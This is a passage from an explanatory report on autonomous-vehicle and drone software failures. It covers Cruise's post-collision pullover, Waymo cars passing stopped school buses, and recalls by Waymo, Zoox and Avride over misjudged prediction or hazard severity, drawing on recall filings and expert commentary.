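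Koopman also objects to how the robotaxi drove before anyone was hurt. While the woman was crossing its lane, it more than doubled its speed, because the prediction module correctly predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more room when she came back. The objection holds without hindsight about the Nissan, since she might have turned round on her own and run back to the pavement.

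No regulator has decided whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA opened an investigation into this question two weeks after the crash. Its *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, covers 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, including five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA found that the car had taken avoiding action in all five. It closed the investigation because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision, not before it, and Cruise no longer had cars on the road.

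### Should a car move after hitting someone?

Koopman writes that the robotaxi "essentially forgot that it had hit a pedestrian". This describes the restart better than the seconds before contact. Before contact, the ADS lost track of her but still braked for whatever was in front of it. After the car stopped, no module used the fact that a person had just been there and no sensor had shown her leaving.

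Exponent says the root cause was that the car misjudged where the impact occurred. Koopman argues, more convincingly, that this error should never have been enough to let the car move. The missing safeguard was a rule that when the car loses track of a person nearby, it must treat that person's location as unknown and possibly underneath the car. This rule needed no new sensor. Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

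There is a reasonable case for clearing the road quickly, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a second collision or hold up an ambulance on its way to the first. Cruise also had particular reasons to worry about blocked lanes, because San Francisco's emergency services had filed dozens of complaints about robotaxis obstructing roads or disrupting emergency scenes. Koopman thinks this criticism may explain the immediate pullover, but the published analysis gives no reason beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an ADS is designed to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip.

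SAE J3016, the standard that defines "minimal risk condition", requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and Koopman notes that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Stopping at the edge of the road lowers the risk from other traffic, but it does nothing for a person under the car, and driving there can kill her. Regulators may be moving away from the word "minimal". A draft amendment to the UN's automated driving regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition".

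Koopman agrees that robotaxis should generally leave traffic lanes quickly, but thinks they should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. In San Francisco the wait could have been short, because remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. By then the car was already pulling over.

The best rule probably depends on what the car has hit. After a scrape between two cars that can still drive, an automatic pullover may well be the safer choice. After contact with a possible person, a pullover is hard to justify even if the software correctly locates the impact, because someone hit by the side of a car can also fall in front of its wheels. Cruise's design permitted a pullover after a side impact with an object the software had classified as a vulnerable road user. That rule would have been unsafe even with a perfect tracker, although such a tracker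 would have prevented this dragging.

Replacing the rules with a planner that learns from driving data would not remove the problem. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) tested such a planner in the driving simulator CARLA and found that it often kept accelerating after a collision, sometimes into further ones. The planner's training data contained only successful drives, so it had no examples of what to do after a crash. Driving on could even improve its overall score, because the car sometimes got free and completed its route despite the penalties.

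### The recall of 950 vehicles

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers first considered a different repair, a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or outside the area closest to the car. They also asked whether the fleet should stop driving until the fix was ready. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify stopping the fleet, and the driverless cars stayed on the road until the company paused them on 26 October.

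Recall 23E-086, dated 2 November 2023, updated the software of the collision detection subsystem. Cruise described the defect as one that could make a car pull over when it should stay still, after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise said an updated car would have stayed still on 2 October, but did not explain how the update achieved this. The recall report does not mention the map error, the late braking or any requirement to wait for remote staff.

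Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 40 percent if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, but only about 5 percent if it was one in 100 million. One crash is too little data to determine the rate, but it makes the lower rates in Cruise's range less likely.

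A recall by another robotaxi company, Zoox, suggests that the weakness was not unique to Cruise. On 8 May 2025, also in San Francisco, an electric scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, though it did not touch the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at very low speeds its cars could stop detecting a person lying right next to them and then start driving again. A separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but it did not keep the car still. Zoox updated the software in all 270 vehicles.

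## How did a change in prediction software lead Waymo cars to pass stopped school buses?

When a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the driver's side) extended, Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on too early, though they hit nobody. Waymo's cars mostly seem to have recognised the bus and its signals well enough to stop, whereas Uber's and Cruise's software had misjudged what was in front of the car.

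The only published explanation is in Waymo's own *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December.

### An old rule and a new prediction

Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", its term for a group that includes public buses and school buses. If the software determines that a car is holding up such a vehicle, the car moves on. This makes sense on a narrow street, for instance, where a bus can't pull out until the car facing it has moved. The rule depends on prediction, because a car can only obstruct a bus that is about to move.

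The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had stopped or was slowing down for a school bus, the ADS sometimes determined that the car might be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The older rule then made the car drive on while the bus was still signalling. According to Waymo, the rule existed before the August release, but this behaviour began only with that release.

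The recall report gives no example of a changed prediction, but suppose the new software is better at anticipating that a stopped bus will soon pull away. This helps the planner at an ordinary bus stop. At a school bus with children boarding, the prediction may be just as accurate, since the bus will leave in half a minute, but it leads the planner to proceed immediately. A test that compared predicted movements with what buses later did would score the new version as an improvement.

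The old rule could also have passed its own tests. Waymo's ADS had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the agency's first investigation. If the rule caused no trouble at school buses in that time, this showed only that it was safe with the predictions it then received. Koopman argues more broadly in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, Waymo's earlier miles are little evidence of safety, because different software drove them. This argument is strongest for situations as rare as a stopped school bus, and it is one reason to retest the whole system after every release.

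Waymo changed the software so that the ADS no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company does not say that it withdrew the new prediction method. The planner presumably had the wrong priorities before August too, but they did no harm while the predictions seldom brought the two duties into conflict. Outsiders can't tell whether the failure occurred between two separate modules, because Waymo's published design groups prediction with planning.

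### From release to recall

Waymo's account in this chronology comes from its recall report, and the rest comes from NHTSA, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) and press reports.

| Date (2025) | At Waymo | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 August | Release with the new prediction method | School year begins in Austin |
| Mid-September | Release reaches most of the fleet | |
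| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 25 September | | First citation that Waymo links to the behaviour |
| October | Engineers identify the behaviour while studying a rise in passes | NHTSA opens an investigation on the 17th |
| 30 October | Safety committee approves a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule | |
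| 5 November | Hotfix starts to reach the cars | Austin ISD receives a letter about the update |
| 14 November | | Last citation that Waymo links to the behaviour |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the hotfix | |
| 20 November | | Austin ISD demands a halt during school travel hours |
| 1 December | | Another car passes an Austin school bus |
| 2 December | Safety board decides on a recall | |
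| 10 December | Recall filed | |

The two events of 22 September may be the same one, but neither document says so. According to NHTSA, the Atlanta car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off. In Waymo's first known event, which the company found through its own monitoring, the car slowed to 5 mph.

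The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. Waymo's chronology leaves out a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), in which Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo planned to file a recall for the fix.

Waymo acknowledges that passing a stopped school bus may increase the risk of a collision, but says the cars' sensors remained fully able to detect people. This safeguard is limited because a child who steps out from in front of a bus may be hidden until the last moment. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

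### Passes that the August release may not explain

Austin ISD recorded more violations than the 12 in the recall report. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 on video between 19 August and 14 November. The district learned of them only because the Atlanta case prompted it to check its stop-arm camera footage. A district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's drivers had reported a Waymo.

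The same report dates the first violations to the opening week of classes, about a month before the new release reached most cars. If that date is right, some Waymo cars were probably passing school buses before they received the August release. According to the recall report, engineers found the behaviour while looking into "increased rates" of passing, which also suggests that the earlier rate was not zero.

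The district's head of transportation gave another explanation in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. He said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. On video from the bus, a car that stops and then leaves because its software determines that it is in the way looks the same as one that treats the stop arm as an ordinary stop sign. A car that never slowed down would not fit the recall's account. Koopman would expect end-to-end machine learning to struggle with rare road rules of this kind, though he does not claim that this was the cause.

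Only the cars' internal records could settle this question. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for others, and for an explanation of each decision. NHTSA does not appear to have published Waymo's answers. In a separate investigation, into a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the public copy of Waymo's reply includes the agency's questions but leaves the answers blank.

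### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the hotfix had reached every car, an empty Waymo passed a school bus in Austin for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video, and the agency calls its findings preliminary.

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance, a service in which people give driverless vehicles information or advice from a distance. The prompt read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another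 car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

The agent in effect served as a sensor, because the ADS could not settle a question of perception and acted on the agent's answer. The exchange was therefore an interface like the one between a tracker and a planner, with the same weak points. The answer contained no measure of confidence. It was also ambiguous, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. A mistaken "No" sent the empty car past a bus that was loading children, a far more serious error than the slightly longer wait that a mistaken "Yes" would have caused.

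The car requests help from an agent because its camera data is inconclusive. If it ignored a "No" as a precaution whenever its cameras still detected a stop arm, it could stay stuck behind a parked bus with a broken arm. A second opinion from another agent, or a more specific question about the stop arm, would avoid this problem but add some delay.

The NTSB has not said why the agent answered as they did. Its preliminary account does not describe the images the agent saw, how old they were or how long the reply took. The agent may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading, but this is a guess. It is also unclear how heavily the ADS weighed the answer against its own evidence. Under the industry's definition, remote assistance only gives advice, and the ADS decides whether to drive on. A month earlier, NHTSA had requested the criteria by which either the ADS or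 remote assistance decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that robotaxis wait for remote assistance before moving again. In Austin, the Waymo car waited, but the advice it received made matters worse. Waiting is still sensible, but it protects people only if the remote assistant can see the scene clearly and is asked a clear question.

### Did the remedy work?

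In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's reassurance of 5 November. This is weaker evidence against the hotfix than it appears, because some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The hotfix had only begun to reach the cars on 5 November, and the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. Koopman counts at least two failed fixes, but one of those failures may have been an unfinished rollout.

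The later incidents are harder to explain away. The district told Fox Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that on 1 December a car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. That month Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test in a parking lot, and the district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers. The district's transportation head said in an article reprinted by the Oregon Legislature that "another two or three violations" followed. After the 12 January incident, another on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route.

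These accounts add up to three to six incidents in the two months after 14 November, since the "two or three" may include the two in January. At the average of 1.5 a week in Austin ISD's letter, there would have been about 13, or somewhat fewer given the school holidays. The rate therefore seems to have fallen, which agrees with Waymo's statement, quoted by Koopman in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, that it had seen "material improvement". But the count may be incomplete, and nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars met a school bus in either period.

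On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead to a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports, quoting the agency's filing, that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight citations from Austin, well below the district's own count, and treats the overall total as confidential.

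Even if most incidents happened after the fix, they could have become much less frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the rollout and the query. The later incidents do show that cars with the updated software kept passing school buses. The hotfix may have failed to correct the order of priority in every situation, or it may have worked as Waymo described while other causes remained. The incident of 12 January points to the second explanation, because the hotfix addressed cars that had detected a bus's signals and left anyway, whereas this car requested information and received a wrong answer. The query is meant to establish the causes, and one incident can't show how common each of them was.

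Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the car. Austin has cameras on its school buses. Atlanta's public schools have recorded six violations, according to Claims Journal, but Koopman points out that the reports from there depended on people who happened to see a robotaxi pass a bus. The first event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to a citation.

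The NTSB opened its investigation in early 2026 and was still working on it in November. It intends to determine a probable cause and issue nonbinding safety recommendations. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### Waymo, the school district and human drivers

Austin ISD wanted the cars off the road during its morning and afternoon school runs until Waymo could show that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that, when Waymo announced the recall, it said the November update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its chief safety officer added that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure covers driving in general, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave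 around stopped school buses.

Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. Five of them passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and School Transportation News reports that Austin ISD records a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers, apparently in a year. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would have added about 54 over a 36-week school year, or roughly 0.8 percent of that total. Its cars were therefore worse than the average driver that autumn if they made up less than 0.8 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. That would be right if about one in 1,300 of those vehicles was a Waymo, which is plausible for a robotaxi fleet in a large city, but the calculation covers only the months before the fix. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, and that number would make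 the comparison much more certain.

The district also had a reason to treat Waymo differently from other offenders. According to Koopman, only about 2 percent of drivers caught by the district's cameras reoffend, so a fine usually works. Fining Waymo doesn't change how its cars drive until engineers find the cause and change the software, and in the meantime every car with the same release can repeat the mistake. The case for a temporary halt was therefore strong in November 2025, when Waymo knew of the defect and some cars were still waiting for the hotfix, and again after 1 December, when a car with the hotfix had passed a bus and the reason was unknown. Koopman notes that Waymo had milder options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

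## What goes wrong when an object is detected but its motion or danger is misjudged?

After a car detects an object, its software has to estimate where the object will go and how much harm a collision would do. Between 2023 and 2026, Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and Avride recalled software that could get one of these estimates wrong or respond badly to a correct one. Most of the collisions were minor. The public explanations come almost entirely from the manufacturers' own recall reports, so the evidence is weaker than for the Tempe crash.

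### A bus that bends

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It had pulled out from a stop in front of the car and then slowed down. The collision damaged the car's front fender and injured no one.

Cruise described the sequence of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The ADS first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. The software kept predicting that the front section would move forward and the rear would follow. The bus began to brake within a few seconds, but the prediction did not change, and the car braked too late. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted actions of the front section, which it could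 no longer see, rather than the actual actions of the rear.

An error of this kind grows quickly. If a bus slows at 1.5 metres per second squared while the software predicts a steady speed, its rear end is 3 metres closer than predicted after two seconds and almost 7 metres closer after three. (These figures are invented.)

Prediction software often simplifies a vehicle to one rigid body that moves in the direction it faces. This works for most cars because their wheels roll forwards and hardly slide sideways. Cruise's software instead modelled the bus as two linked sections, which is more accurate, but the cruder model would probably have done better here. Software that treated the rear section as a separate box would have predicted its movement only from the box's own motion, and the box was slowing down.

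Cruise has not published what the tracker sent to the prediction module. The prediction module may have received the rear section's decreasing speed and given it too little weight, or the tracker may have produced one speed for the whole bus. The same uncertainty remains about Herzberg's tracking history at Tempe.

Cruise called the problem exceptionally rare and pointed out that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another such collision. But the feature responsible arrived in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so any miles driven before then don't show how rare the problem was. Cruise's simulations are more relevant. The company said they showed that a collision was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, because it depended on the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and when the bus braked. Cruise updated its cars within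 two days and recalled the software on all 300 of them.

### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out into the traffic lane on its right. An empty Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

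Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck. The ADS may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly as a result. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Neither document describes the path the software predicted.

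The rigid-body simplification could produce such an error. Suppose the pickup moves at 10 metres per second and its body points 15 degrees away from its direction of travel. Software that assumes the pickup is moving in the direction it points will predict that it shifts 2.6 metres sideways from its actual path every second. If the pickup points towards the turn lane, it will seem about to clear the Waymo's path.

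Alternatively, the software may have recognised that the pickup was under tow and treated it like a trailer, which normally swings back into line behind the vehicle pulling it. This fits Waymo's wording better, because the company stresses that the pickup stayed at an angle and was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle", which matters most if the software predicted that the pickup would soon straighten out. In that case the mistake closely resembled Cruise's, since both companies' software linked a visible object to another vehicle and predicted that the object would follow that vehicle.

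On either explanation, the prediction relied on how such vehicles usually move, even though the pickup was plainly moving differently. Uber's software had similarly predicted that Herzberg would follow a lane.

Waymo plausibly described encounters with such a combination as exceptionally rare. Once a car came up behind the pickup, though, a collision may have been quite likely, since two Waymo cars hit it within minutes of each other. Waymo has not said whether any of its other cars passed the pickup safely. The company began updating its fleet nine days after the collisions and recalled the software on 444 vehicles in February 2024.

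### A utility pole with a low damage score

A planner also needs an estimate of how bad a collision would be, because a car should not brake hard for a plastic bag. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. It was travelling at 8 mph, according to the federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) is unusually specific. A collision could occur only if four conditions coincided:

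- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system assigned the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of the harm that a collision with the object would cause. A low score could lead a planner to drive into a pole. Suppose, hypothetically, that the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by a damage score between 0 and 1, then compares the result with a penalty for abandoning the manoeuvre. If the collision is certain but the damage score is 0.01, the expected damage is 0.01, and the planner continues if the penalty for abandoning the pullover is 0.05. A better detector would not help,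 because the car has already detected the pole and the calculation treats the collision as certain.

Detection therefore seems to have worked, but the assigned severity was wrong. Driscoll divides objects into those a car must not hit and those it may hit. This scheme has the same weakness, because one wrong value can put a solid obstacle in the harmless class.

The map makes it harder to call this a pure interface failure. Waymo's remedy included changes to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the map of the alley did not. In Leveson's terms, a map that does not meet its specification is a failed component. Waymo has not published its requirements for the damage score.

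The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how a low score for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Part of the answer is that the wrong score has no effect while the car keeps to the middle of the alley, the map has a hard edge, or a rubbish bin that the car would avoid stands beside the pole. In any of these cases, testers who look only at whether the car hits anything would miss the wrong score. Directly checking the scores assigned to common fixed objects would avoid this problem.

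By 6 June, Waymo had updated the map and the software on 672 vehicles. It described the software change as an improved response to poles. That could mean that poles now get a higher damage score, that the planner relies less on the score, or both.

### Gates and chains

The filings give much less detail about how Waymo's cars came to hit gates and chains. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), which opened an investigation of the company's cars in May 2024, covers 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency soon cited seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more with such barriers. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury.

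In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions either to how its cars detected the barriers or to how they then responded. This may mean that perception caused some collisions and the planner caused others, but Waymo gives no breakdown.

NHTSA told Waymo in a letter that several of the incidents under investigation involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. This is a fair criticism of the car as a whole, but it does not show that the planner was at fault, because an object that is obvious to a person can still be hard for a detector to pick up. A chain across a driveway, for instance, is thin enough to return very few lidar points.

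In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles, which it had already updated months earlier. It said the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, a weaker claim than Cruise's assurance that its bus collision would not recur. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while the update was still reaching the fleet, and the recall report does not give that car's software version. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, NHTSA later closed its investigation without further action after finding 109 crash reports and one injury across all the types of incident it had examined.

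### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

This is the clearest of Waymo's cases of a hazard that the car detected and then gave too little weight. However, the word "potentially" suggests that the software had not determined whether the car could get through. Slowing down is a reasonable first response because it gives the sensors more time. But if the car reaches the edge of the water and the software still cannot tell, driving in slowly is safe only if the water is shallow.

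Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another driver may hit the stationary car from behind. That may be why Waymo's software behaved this way on higher-speed roads in particular, but the company does not give a reason.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This immediate remedy did not change how the cars respond to water. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it.

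### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in two groups:

- **Phoenix, 11 and 19 April.** Six cars did not recognise signs that closed a ramp, and drove past them into planned construction zones.
- **San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May.** Seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

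Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases the ADS put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. For example, a planner might move a car out of the way of a slow truck and into the lane behind the cones because that lane is empty. If the software had recognised the closure, the planner gave too much weight to the truck and too little to the closure. If it had not, the planner lacked the information it needed to avoid the lane. Waymo's wording does not show how many of the seven cars made each error, or whether some made both.

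Waymo's fix does not show whether the cars failed to recognize construction zones or gave them too little priority, because it addressed both. The new software improved recognition of the zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in such a zone, which helps in either case. Waymo had stopped or restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

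The problem continued after the update. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it.

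About a week after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them, and one for cars that fail to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

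### Too much confidence at Zoox and Avride

Zoox's recall of May 2025 most closely resembles the cases of the bus and the towed pickup. On 8 April, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, without injuries. Zoox described the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). When a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The planner could then choose a path based on that prediction and be unable to avoid a collision when the car remained stopped.

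Zoox does not describe the path. If the software predicted that the car would cross the lane, the planner might have aimed for the space behind it, which never opened up.

A planner uses the confidence of a prediction to decide which outcomes to prepare for. Suppose a prediction module assigns a probability of 95 percent to a car pulling out, but cars in that situation pull out only 70 percent of the time and stop the other 30 percent. A planner that ignores outcomes with a probability below 10 percent will not prepare for the car to stop. The module still ranked the most likely outcome first, so a test that scored only its top prediction would not reveal the problem.

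Zoox found in simulation that the collision could happen only above 40 mph. This is plausible because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph needs more than twice the distance it needs at 30 mph. At lower speeds, the robotaxi could probably still stop after its prediction proved wrong. Zoox resumed driverless service on slower roads two days after the crash and had updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

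More caution is not always safer. In March 2025 Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles because they could brake hard unexpectedly, for example when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. *Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking* (2025), a copy of the recall record, does not identify the module responsible.

A third Zoox recall, in December 2025, is only partly related. Zoox had counted 62 cases in which its robotaxis crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections. The causes it listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) include "mislabeled double parked vehicles", routing changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. A car that labels a waiting vehicle as double-parked could well drive around it, but Zoox does not say whether this was the mistake or how many of the 62 cases involved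 such labels.

Avride, which tests self-driving cars in Texas with an operator on board, recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August 2026. Its cars could veer or merge into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there, and with so little warning that the operator might not have time to intervene. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride blames unspecified constraints in certain scenarios, in which the automated driving system may make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

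Avride's wording resembles Zoox's, but Zoox refers to confidence in a prediction and Avride to confidence in a manoeuvre. Avride's description could apply to a car that never detected the other vehicle or to one that detected it and misjudged its motion. Avride's new software prevents a lane change when it identifies a potential conflict. This is weak evidence that the old software changed lanes even though it had identified one, but Avride does not say so.

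### Where the errors arose

Every explanation in this table comes from the manufacturer. The last column therefore grades how much of the mechanism the company has disclosed.

| Case | What perception detected | What the planner received | What the planner did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, bus | Both sections, then only the rear | Prediction that the rear would follow the hidden front | Braked too late | Detailed |
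| Waymo, towed pickup | Apparently the pickup and its angle | Wrong prediction of its path | Did not avoid the pickup | Partial |
| Waymo, utility pole | The pole | Low damage score; map without a hard edge | Continued the pullover | Detailed, but score undefined |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Unclear | Unclear | Did not avoid the barrier | Poor |
| Waymo, flood | Potentially impassable water | Unpublished | Slowed but did not stop | Partial |
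| Waymo, Phoenix freeways | Missed the meaning of the closure signs | Apparently no closure | Entered the zone | Partial |
| Waymo, Bay Area freeways | Unclear | Unclear | Drove between the cones | Poor |
| Zoox, driveway | A car creeping forward, then stopping | Overconfident prediction that it would pull out | Chose a path that relied on this | Detailed |
| Avride, lane changes | Unclear | Unclear | Moved over without yielding | Poor |

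In both the bus and driveway collisions, the prediction module's output was wrong before the planner used it, but that error is only part of the explanation. The sensors had a view of the object as it slowed or stopped, so the car had evidence against the prediction while there may still have been time to brake. The accounts of both collisions leave out whether that evidence reached the planner and whether the planner had any rule for using it.

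The flood case is different because the error, as far as Waymo has described it, was in how the planner responded to an uncertain warning. The company reports no wrong estimate. Waymo's school bus recall also involved a planner with the wrong priorities, but in that case a new prediction method caused those priorities to affect the vehicles' behavior.

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank or marked it "not reported" in its filings on the pickup, the pole, the gates, the flood and the construction zones, so outsiders have to infer the cause from the description of the defect and the remedy.

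## What happens when a machine acts on a false or outdated estimate of its own state?

In most of the driving cases, the software misjudged other road users or obstacles, but a machine can also misjudge its own state. Its state estimate is its calculation of its position, altitude, speed or situation, such as whether it is in the air or on the ground. Software produces this estimate by combining data from several sensors, and other modules use it to choose the next action. After a landing, the software usually switches off the engines, but on the Mars Polar Lander, one of Leveson's examples, it switched them off during the descent.

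### Two drones that switched off in the air

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing a software upgrade for its MK30 delivery drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. After a test delivery, one drone flew back to its landing pad and began to descend. At 217 feet (66 metres), its software cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone's software did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Both drones fell to the ground, but nobody was hurt.

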